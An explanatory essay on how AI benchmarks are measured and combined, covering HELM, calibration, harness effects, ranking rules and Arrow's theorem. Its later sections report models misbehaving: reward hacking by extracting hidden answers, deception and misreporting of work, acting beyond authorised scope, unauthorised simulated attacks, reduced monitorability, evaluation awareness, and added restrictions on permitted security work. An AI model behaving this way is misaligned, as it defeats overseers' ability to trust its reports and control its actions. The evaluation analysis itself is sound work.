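If two benchmarks have standardised loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on the same ability and share nothing else, their scores will correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Suppose two mathematics benchmarks have this correlation, but each also correlates at 0.7 with a translation benchmark. The mathematics benchmarks then have convergent validity but little discriminant validity, so a high score on them may reflect general competence, or simply a larger model, more than mathematical ability.

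### Altered inputs

To measure robustness, Liang and colleagues ran invariance tests like those in CheckList, with harmless changes such as misspellings and different capitalisation. They then counted the worst result for each case:

robust accuracy = share of cases the model gets right in every version

They measured fairness in the same way, but replaced words with their equivalents in African American English or changed terms that indicate race or gender. Both tests work on any classification or question-answering data and need no information about who wrote the text.

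Robust accuracy depends on how many versions the tester makes. A model that is right on 90% of the cases in each of four versions has a robust accuracy of 90% if it fails on the same cases each time, but 66% if its errors are independent. Two robust accuracies are therefore comparable only if they come from the same set of changes.

A model can also pass these tests by ignoring the input. For two scenarios, Liang and colleagues therefore used contrast sets, in which someone has edited each case to change the right answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the small model GPT-J answered 55% of questions correctly but got only 3.6% of cases right in every version. A model that answers "yes" to almost everything would produce this pattern, because it would get about half the questions right but fail at least one version of nearly every case.

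Changing a few words does not reproduce every difference between two groups' writing. Liang and colleagues also compared results by group where the data recorded who wrote a text, but most of the data sets did not. On real tweets, Meta's OPT needed 1.506 bits per byte to encode White English and 2.114, or 40% more, to encode African American English, where fewer bits mean better prediction.

All these tests cover cases close to the original ones. HELM did not measure robustness to a larger distribution shift, such as a switch to data from a new hospital. Liang and colleagues explain that measuring it requires data labelled by source and knowledge of what the models were trained on.

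### Calibration error

The bank plans to pass the doubtful messages to staff, so it needs to know how far to trust the model's confidence. The usual metric is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the predictions by confidence, divides them into bins and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

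The table gives invented results for three equal bins. The model's confidence and overall accuracy are the same on familiar messages and on messages about a new product.

| Bin | Average confidence | Accuracy, familiar messages | Accuracy, new product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident third | 70% | 66% | 79% |
| Middle third | 90% | 86% | 84% |
| Most confident third | 98% | 97% | 86% |
| All messages | 86% | 83% | 83% |

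The model's overall accuracy is the same on familiar messages and on messages about the new product. On familiar messages, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 4, 4 and 1 points, so the ECE is (4 + 4 + 1)/3 = 3 points. On messages about the new product, the gaps are 9, 6 and 12 points, so the ECE is 9 points. If staff handle the third of messages on which the model is least confident, the model correctly sorts 91.5% of the remaining familiar messages, which meets the pass mark, but only 85% of the remaining messages about the new product.

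Calibration can therefore fail under a shift that leaves accuracy intact, so the bank has to measure it separately on each test distribution. The straight lines that Miller and colleagues found relate one accuracy to another and don't show whether confidence stays calibrated. OWE-Bench provides some recent, related evidence. Its models largely kept their order on the hidden cases, but their forecasts of their hidden scores were overconfident. However, these forecasts were about a whole attempt's score rather than single answers, and without similar forecasts for the provided cases, it is unclear whether the move to hidden cases caused the overconfidence.

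The choice of bins can distort the ECE. With one bin instead of three, it would be 3 points in both columns, because errors in opposite directions would cancel. Small bins inflate the ECE through random variation. HELM used up to 1,000 cases per scenario and ten bins of equal size, so even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of about 3 points.

The ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely ending for a short description, text-davinci-002 had an accuracy of 81.5% and an ECE of 28.6 points. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 18.5 points, and the model must have been underconfident on some cases.

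A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence scores either. A model that is right 83% of the time and always reports 83% confidence has an ECE of zero, but the bank could not use those identical scores to pick out doubtful messages. HELM therefore also reports accuracy on the 10% of cases with the highest confidence, and the average accuracy as that share varies from 0 to 100%.

### How the metrics were related

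HELM measured several properties on the same cases, so its results show which ones a tester can predict from accuracy. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were very strongly correlated across its scenarios. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to their choice of metrics, since they measured robustness and fairness as accuracy on slightly altered cases.

Even so, a model's accuracy did not always predict how well it would do on altered text. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was the third most accurate on questions about stories, with 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the text contained small errors. On HellaSwag, the fairness changes reversed the order of two models. Cohere's largest model fell from 81.1% to about 66%, while TNLG v2 fell from 79.9% to 67.8%.

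Calibration was harder to predict from accuracy. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of common-sense questions, with a correlation above 0.8, but had larger calibration errors on HellaSwag, which also tests common sense, with a correlation above 0.85. A tester who assumed that the relation measured on one scenario held for the other would have got its direction wrong.

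Models also ranked differently on toxicity and gender bias. In head-to-head comparisons, T0++ produced the most toxic text but was among the three models with the least gender bias, and OpenAI's older davinci model showed nearly the reverse. Models that did better on the fairness metric tended to write text with more gender bias. A single "safety" score would have hidden these differences. However, toxicity was close to zero in most scenarios, so a ranking by toxicity may depend on very few cases.

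### Choosing and reserving the test data

The bank's recent messages come from the distribution it knows, so it should also test on messages from later months or about new products, and collect extra messages from small groups of customers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues recommend defining the full range of tasks first and then sampling from it. In their review, 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on data that happened to be available. They give the example of mathematics exams that forbid calculators, where examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those problems won't predict how it handles larger numbers.

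HELM consists mainly of existing public data sets, and Liang and colleagues could not determine how much the models had trained on them. The test labels for one set, RAFT, were private, so they held back part of its public training data to use as a test. The test questions in HELM's successor were public, which later let Hasan and colleagues train small models on them.

The bank has an advantage because its messages have never been public. It should set the final test aside before anyone writes instructions for the model or compares candidates. It also has to limit how often it uses that test, and the theory suggests that feedback on many criteria can use up a test set faster than feedback on one. Sending messages to a commercial model discloses them to its developer, so the bank should withhold the right answers and save some messages for later versions. For public benchmarks, Bean, Kearns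 and colleagues recommend a private set of questions and a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark in their training data.

### Fixing the conditions

Before HELM, different developers usually ran different tests on their models. On average, a model had published results on 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and two prominent models had no data set in common. Liang and colleagues raised the average to 96.0% and gave every model the same instructions, usually with five worked examples.

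Identical conditions can still favour one model. A tester can put a multiple-choice question to a language model in at least three ways, and on OpenBookQA the choice decided which of two models did better:

| How the tester presents the options | OPT | Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, corrected for how likely each option is by itself | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| One at a time | 44.6% | 44.4% |
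| All together, as in an exam | 30.9% | 69.6% |

OPT leads Anthropic's model by 3 points in the first row and trails it by 39 in the last. If each model gets its best format, Anthropic's leads by 11. Each comparison measures something different, even though the first and last rows are both "standardised".

Even the choice of worked examples can change a model's score. With three different sets of examples, davinci scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 on the same questions. The choice made little difference for most models, and the median range was below 0.03 for 24 of 28. A tester has to repeat the measurement with different examples to find out how much a particular model's score depends on them.

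In robotics, one hidden setting can greatly change a model's score. In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the published scores of models that control simulated robots. When they took the robot's position from the wrong source in the simulator, one model's success rate fell from 97.8% to 42%. Another model scored zero on a benchmark because it needed an input that existed only in its developer's private copy of the simulator. After they rebuilt the missing part, the model scored 59.7%, still 8 points below the published figure.

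### One model and two harnesses

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how large such effects remain with the newest models. This benchmark consists of small games whose rules and goal the player has to discover without instructions. A program called a harness shows the model each state of the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

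| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs that differ in both reasoning effort and harness. When both runs use maximum effort, the difference between harnesses is 36 points. Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, so whether more reasoning helps depends on the harness.

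Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the lower figure came from the Standard harness, and TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement, but one of 55 points instead of 92.

OpenAI had argued for the other harness before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and compressing its history tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument has some merit because users could turn on the same settings. ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses, which it uses for different purposes. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal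 conditions, and the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with its developer's own tools. The bank should test each model in the setup it would use.

### How to score cheating

A model's measured performance also depends on the rule for scoring its answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

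| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first rule, METR's standard one, measures how well the model does the work as intended, but a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out avoids assuming that it would have failed, but removes all the data for several of the long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more.

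METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, that the model was not far beyond its competitors. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The cheating rate is a separate property that could be informative to users, and it arguably deserves its own line in the results. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review.

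### Uncertainty and gaps

HELM tests models on at most 1,000 cases per scenario, usually with three sets of worked examples. On HellaSwag, text-davinci-002 scored 81.5% and Cohere's model 81.1%. If the models' errors are unrelated, the difference between their scores on 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so these results can't establish which model is better. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their claims may not be statistically significant.

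The HELM paper also has a section on what the benchmark lacks. HELM covered only English and had no tests of medical, financial or educational text. It did not measure how well people worked with the models, which later proved decisive in the trial of medical advice. The section also lists customer service as missing, although one of the RAFT tasks consists of customers' questions to a bank. Publishing these gaps helps keep readers from assuming that the evaluation covered everything important.

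### Cost and coverage

HELM's evaluation took 4,939 runs, each of one model on one scenario. Liang and colleagues report that the runs cost $38,001 for commercial models and used about 19,500 GPU hours for the others. They left the commercial models out of some experiments on prompts because of the expense. Newer tests can cost far more per model. ARC Prize's 12 runs of Astra, at six levels of effort with both harnesses, cost about $359,000 in total, more than nine times what HELM's runs cost for all its commercial models.

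For a fixed number of cases, testing more scenarios also makes each measurement less precise. With 16,000 cases, a tester can measure one model's accuracy on a single scenario to within about 0.8 points, or on 16 scenarios to within about 3 points each. The single-scenario test is better for choosing between two similar models for one task, but the broader test is more likely to find an unexpected failure. Many of the failures described so far were much larger than 3 points, so the broader test could still detect them.

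Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which created HELM, later gave up some of its breadth. *HELM Lite* (2023), which calls the original "quite heavyweight", measured only capabilities and left safety to a separate benchmark. *HELM Capabilities* (2025) continued this approach, alongside separate leaderboards for safety, instruction following and several languages. Both versions kept the common framework, and CRFM still published every prompt so that others could reproduce the results. But CRFM stopped trying to measure all seven properties on the same cases. Capability and safety are now tested on different prompts, which makes trade-offs between them harder to see.

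Publishing prompts makes mistakes easier to find. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) carries a June 2026 correction for a bug that had left out the passages some questions were about. Fixing it changed some scores only slightly. Those questions may have been a small part of the total. If they were not, the models could answer many of them without the passage, and the test measured reading comprehension less than it seemed to.

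CRFM intended HELM to be a "living" benchmark. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, the project went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, with no new evaluations planned for its official leaderboards. The code and old results remain available, but others will have to run any comparisons that include newer models.

In robotics, few developers test their models broadly. Choi and colleagues collected 657 published results for at least 509 models on 17 benchmarks. Of those models, 81% had results on only one benchmark, 6% had results on three or more, and three models had results on five or more. At most 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a result, compared with 17.9% for language models before HELM. The true coverage may be somewhat higher, because developers may have used benchmarks outside the 17 or left some results unpublished.

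Testing models on many benchmarks takes a lot of labour. Each benchmark needs its own simulator and software, and most models need further training for each one. Connecting six models to 14 benchmarks separately takes 84 integrations. Choi and colleagues built a common interface that each model and each benchmark connects to once, which reduces the number to 20. Running simulations in parallel also cut the time for one benchmark from about 14 hours to 18 minutes. However, the interface records only whether the robot succeeded, so a model could have results on all 14 benchmarks without anyone having measured whether it moves safely.

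The bank can limit its costs by testing in stages. It could first run every candidate on a few hundred messages and discard any candidates far below the pass marks, then spend most of its budget on the remaining two or three. The first stage should be lenient, because a model with slightly lower accuracy may have much better calibration. The last test must then use messages that no candidate has sorted before.

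## How several scores are combined into a ranking

After testing, the bank has several scores for each model and one contract to award. If one model scores best on every property, the choice is easy. Otherwise, the choice depends partly on how the bank combines the scores, and reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same results.

### Five rules and three models

Suppose three models have these scores on three properties, each measured from 0 to 100:

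| | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Mean | Worst score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79 | 79 | 70 | **76** | 70 | 50% |
| B | 72 | 72 | 73 | 72.3 | **72** | 33% |
| C | 80 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 20 | **67%** |

A has the best mean, B has the best worst score, and C has the best win rate. A model's win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons it wins across all opponents and properties. C wins all four of its comparisons on the first two properties and loses both on the third. In the win rate, C's 50-point loss to A on property 3 counts no more than its one-point win on property 1.

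With the mean, a point gained on one property makes up for a point lost on any other, so the ranking depends on the scale used for each property. If someone recorded property 3 as a fraction (0.70, 0.73 and 0.20), C would have the highest mean. That mistake is easy to spot, but there is no obvious way to convert seconds or dollars into points of accuracy. The exact weights often matter less than the scales. A has the highest weighted mean as long as property 3 gets between about 2% and 70% of the weight, so a bank that is unsure of its weights could still choose A with some confidence.

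When models are ranked by their worst score, a high score on one property cannot make up for a low score on another. B would still win if A had scored 100 on the first two properties. This rule also requires the scores to be on comparable scales.

The win rate uses only the order of the models on each property, so it can combine scores in different units, such as accuracy and seconds. However, it is sensitive to duplicate properties. In the example, properties 1 and 2 have identical scores and may measure the same ability. Merging them would give all three models a win rate of 50%, so C leads only because the two properties are counted separately.

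A fourth rule sets a minimum score for each property. With a minimum of 60, A and B pass, and the bank needs another rule to choose between them. At 75, every model fails. The first three rules can't give that result, because they always rank one model first, even if none is fit for use.

The fifth option is to list the Pareto front, which contains every model that no other model matches or beats on every property. A, B and C are all on it, so the bank gets a shortlist but no winner. The shortlist grows quickly with the number of properties. If 20 models' scores on different properties were unrelated, about four models would typically be on the front with two properties, seven with three and nearly all 20 with ten. Allouah and Duchi showed with their attacks that publishing results for the whole front also makes a hidden test set easier to exploit.

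### Adding two weak models

Now suppose two weak models enter the comparison, D with scores of 50, 50 and 60, and E with 50, 50 and 55.

| | Win rate among three models | Win rate among five models |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 75% |
| B | 33% | 67% |
| C | 67% | 67% |

A now leads, although its scores and C's have not changed, because A beats both added models on every property and C beats them on only two. Whoever chooses which weak models to include can therefore determine which strong model ranks first. The added models do not change the order of A, B and C by mean or by worst score, and neither is on the Pareto front.

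Adding a model can also reverse the order of two others in real results. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked language models on each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, using HELM's data on accuracy, time and length. They averaged each model's ranks on the three metrics, which gives the same order as the win rate. On world history, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 was fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, put GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

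### Arrow's theorem

A cleverer rule of the same type would not solve the problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining voters' rankings has some serious defect. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three models and three tasks, no rule that uses only each task's ranking can meet all of these conditions:

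1. It produces a consistent overall ranking from any possible set of task rankings.
2. If every task ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
3. No single task always determines the overall ranking.
4. The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two against each other.

The fourth condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The win rate violates it, because D and E changed the order of A and C without changing any comparison between them.

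A majority rule meets the fourth condition. It ranks one model above another if it is better on most properties, whatever other models exist. But it fails the first condition, because the majorities can form a circle. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from MMLU's questions on formal logic:

| | Accuracy (higher is better) | Time in seconds (lower is better) | Length in bytes (lower is better) |
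|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. No ranking of the three models agrees with all three comparisons.

Gordienko and colleagues searched different sets of three metrics and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. If a single cycle is enough for a subject to count, most subjects should have one by chance. The data cover 23 models, which form 1,771 groups of three, and random rankings on three metrics would produce a cycle in an average of one group out of 18.

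Real metrics are not random, which offers a way around the theorem. Suppose we can line up the models so that each metric ranks one model first and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Models lined up by size might fit, if the smallest ranks first on speed, the largest on accuracy, and one in the middle on some measure of value for money. Social choice theorists call such rankings single-peaked, and majority rule can't produce a cycle from them. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of model sets and metric sets on MMLU. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject.

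A consistent and stable ranking can still be a poor guide. The scores of A, B and C are single-peaked when the models are arranged in the order C, A, B. The majority rule puts C first whether or not D and E are included, although C scores only 20 on property 3.

Arrow's theorem does not cover the mean, because the mean uses the size of each score as well as the order. But the mean requires points on different tasks to be comparable. Zhang and Hardt point out that this is doubtful even for tasks with similar scales, because gaining a point may be much easier on one task than on another. Progress on the easier task then raises the mean more.

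### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily trivial changes alter the way real benchmarks rank models, and whether this depends on how diverse the tasks are. Their diversity measure is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings agree no more than random ones would.

Zhang and Hardt used a different kind of trivial change for each way of combining scores. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they calculated the effect of replacing some of the correct answers with random labels. Suppose two models score 80% and 70% on a yes-or-no task. With random labels on half the questions, their expected scores are 65% and 60%, so their order on the task stays the same. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and added weaker ones. In both cases, they searched for the changes that would disturb the overall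 ranking most.

| Benchmark that averages scores | Diversity | Pairs of models that swap order | Largest move, as a share of the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

The correlation between diversity and the share of swapped pairs was 0.96 for the benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. In more than half of the win-rate benchmarks, at least one model could move by half the length of the list or more, which is six places on a list of 13 leading models.

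Much of this trade-off follows from the definitions. Random labels on half of a task's questions halve the gaps between models, which has the same effect on the ranking as halving the task's weight. Zhang and Hardt allowed random labels on about 99% of a task's questions, so they were in effect searching for the weights that changed the ranking most. Changing the weights cannot change the ranking if all tasks agree but usually can if they disagree, so some correlation was to be expected.

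The effect of milder changes is more informative. When at least half the labels in every task had to stay correct, which keeps each task's weight between half and all of its original value, one of OpenLLM's 100 models could still move about 45 places. This is also a worst case, and a leaderboard's operator would rarely choose the most disruptive weights by accident. But a developer who wants a better rank has a reason to look for favourable weights, and can defend many of them as reasonable.

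### The case for one index

The choice of rule matters little when the models rank similarly on every task. A model that beats the others on every task comes first by mean, worst score and win rate, and it is the only model on the Pareto front.

Tests of language models' capabilities often agree. Gordienko and colleagues cite two studies which found that a single underlying factor can account for most of the differences between models' benchmark results. Strong correlations between benchmarks are enough to produce this pattern. If every pair among ten benchmarks had a correlation of 0.72, one factor would explain 75% of the variation. An index of that factor is less noisy than any single benchmark, because the quirks of individual tests partly cancel.

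The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is an index of this kind. It combines dozens of benchmarks using a formula much like the one from educational testing that Sun, Yu and colleagues used to estimate the difficulty of questions, but applied to whole benchmarks:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI assigns each model one capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and fits all of these values to the known scores. The slope determines how sharply a benchmark's scores rise with capability.

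The index is mainly meant to track progress over time, even though models from different years have rarely taken the same tests. Suppose an old model scored 88% on an easy benchmark, a new model scored 50% on a hard benchmark, and a third model scored 95% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are set to 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty is set to 0, the third model's scores give it a capability of about 3 and put the hard benchmark's difficulty at about 4. The old model's capability is then about 2 and the new model's about 4, although they took no test in common. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so a model with twice the index value is not twice as capable.

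### What an index cannot show

A single factor explains less of the variation in benchmark scores among the leading models than among all models. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a general ability and an unrelated part specific to that benchmark, which has a standard deviation of 5 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, two benchmarks will have a correlation of 0.8. If its standard deviation is only 3 points among the leading models, the correlation among them will be about 0.26. An index that tracks several years of progress very well can therefore be a poor guide for a buyer choosing between this month's best models.

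An index may also fail to reflect a property that does not follow general capability, so adding safety tests to a capability index does not make it a measure of safety. If a newer model gains 5 points on each of nine capability tests and loses 30 on a test of honesty, its mean over the ten tests still rises by 1.5 points. A fitted index can reflect the loss even less. If honesty scores are unrelated to capability, the best-fitting slope for the honesty test is close to zero, so the test has almost no influence on the index.

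HELM showed that calibration could improve or worsen as accuracy rose, depending on the scenario. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, but eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it was also harder to monitor by reading its written reasoning. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This result and OpenAI's seem to test the same property but disagree, so "staying within scope" may cover several properties that need separate scores.

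Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is more capable but less useful for some tasks. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, it turned known browser flaws into working attacks in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI tightened the model's restrictions because of this ability, and acknowledges that the model is less helpful than GPT-6 Astra with permitted security work.

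These comparisons show that a buyer can't infer other properties from a higher index value. They cover only a few versions from one developer, so they can't establish how often those properties diverge from capability.

### Two scores for performance under shift

A benchmark can also publish a small number of summary scores instead of one. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that predict where road users will move next, for use in self-driving cars. The researchers divided about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's driving data in three ways, each keeping one kind of unusual scene out of training: scenes with many irrelevant road users, scenes with hidden dangers, or scenes with unusual road layouts. For the first kind, they also removed the irrelevant road users before testing, which should not change the correct prediction.

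A model that was poor to begin with may lose little under a shift, so Navarro and colleagues measure two things. Quality compares a model's errors with those of a naive predictor that knows only the car's own past movement. Stability compares them with the errors of the same model when it is trained and tested on a random division of the scenes. Both start from the same ratio:

ratio = reference error / model's error

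Navarro and colleagues divide the naive predictor's error by the model's, so errors of 12 metres and 3 metres give a ratio of 4. For each of five error measures, they take the square root of the product of the ratios for familiar and unseen scenes. Ratios of 4 and 1 give a score of 2, whereas an ordinary average would give 2.5, so uneven performance lowers the score. They then average these scores over the five measures and the three shifts.

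The table shows the results, with averages calculated from the scores for each shift. The last column is the share of unseen dangerous scenes in which a predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path.

| Model | Quality | Stability | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 | 6.6% |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 | 3.2% |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 | 7.0% |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 | 7.8% |
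| Naive predictor | 1.00 | 1.03 | 5.3% |

The rankings by quality and by stability are almost the reverse of each other. Averaging the two scores would have hidden this, and the average would have depended mostly on quality, because quality varies much more between models.

Each of the two scores is still an average, and both can hide how often a model's predictions collide. Wayformer has the highest quality score, yet its predictions collide more often than those of the naive predictor, which isn't given the positions of other road users. Its accurate paths make up for the collisions in the average, much as C's first two scores made up for its third in the win rate. AutoBot has the lowest stability score, partly because its collision rate rose by 45% between familiar and unseen dangerous scenes, but it has the fewest collisions.

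Only AutoBot would meet a requirement to be at least as good as the naive predictor on all five measures. But AutoBot is not on the Pareto front for quality and stability, because Wayformer beats it on both. Someone who averaged first and then shortlisted models from the front would discard the only model that meets the requirement.

A stability score above 1 may only mean that the scenes were easier. When unusual road layouts were kept out of training, the naive predictor's error in the car's final position fell from 10.6 to 8.0 metres even on familiar scenes, which accounts for its high stability. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per division of the data and attribute all the differences to the shift. Another random seed would also have changed the errors, so a difference such as 0.95 against 0.97 may be due to chance.

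### A minimum requirement at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI applied a minimum requirement to one of its own models, shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

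The model had improved in other ways. Mint reports that it was less prone to "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. But a model that keeps going is also more likely to carry on without permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting its work. If OpenAI had judged the model by an average, greater persistence could have offset the deception, which a minimum requirement prevents.

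OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's summary of the tests, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In early tests, it was also easier to persuade to break its rules, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses.

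OpenAI therefore released a model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra in one aspect of honest reporting, less than two months after it held back another model partly for poor reporting. The two decisions could be consistent if leaving out an obstacle is less serious than misreporting an action, or if the new model's results were above the minimum. Outsiders would need the pass marks as well as the results to check this. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception", and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers restrictions, deception and ease of monitoring under separate headings. Readers can therefore apply their own minimum to each property, which they could not do with an overall safety score.

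A model that just fails a minimum requirement may be no worse than one that just passes. The risk of at least one unlucky failure also grows with the number of tests, as it does with the number of small slices of a test set, so a developer who sets many requirements needs larger tests or a rule for repeating them.

Repeating a failed test after more training causes a different problem, because a property that guided the training is no longer held out. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which makes their similar alignment scores harder to interpret. thezvi argues that similar scores may mean safety is getting worse, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.
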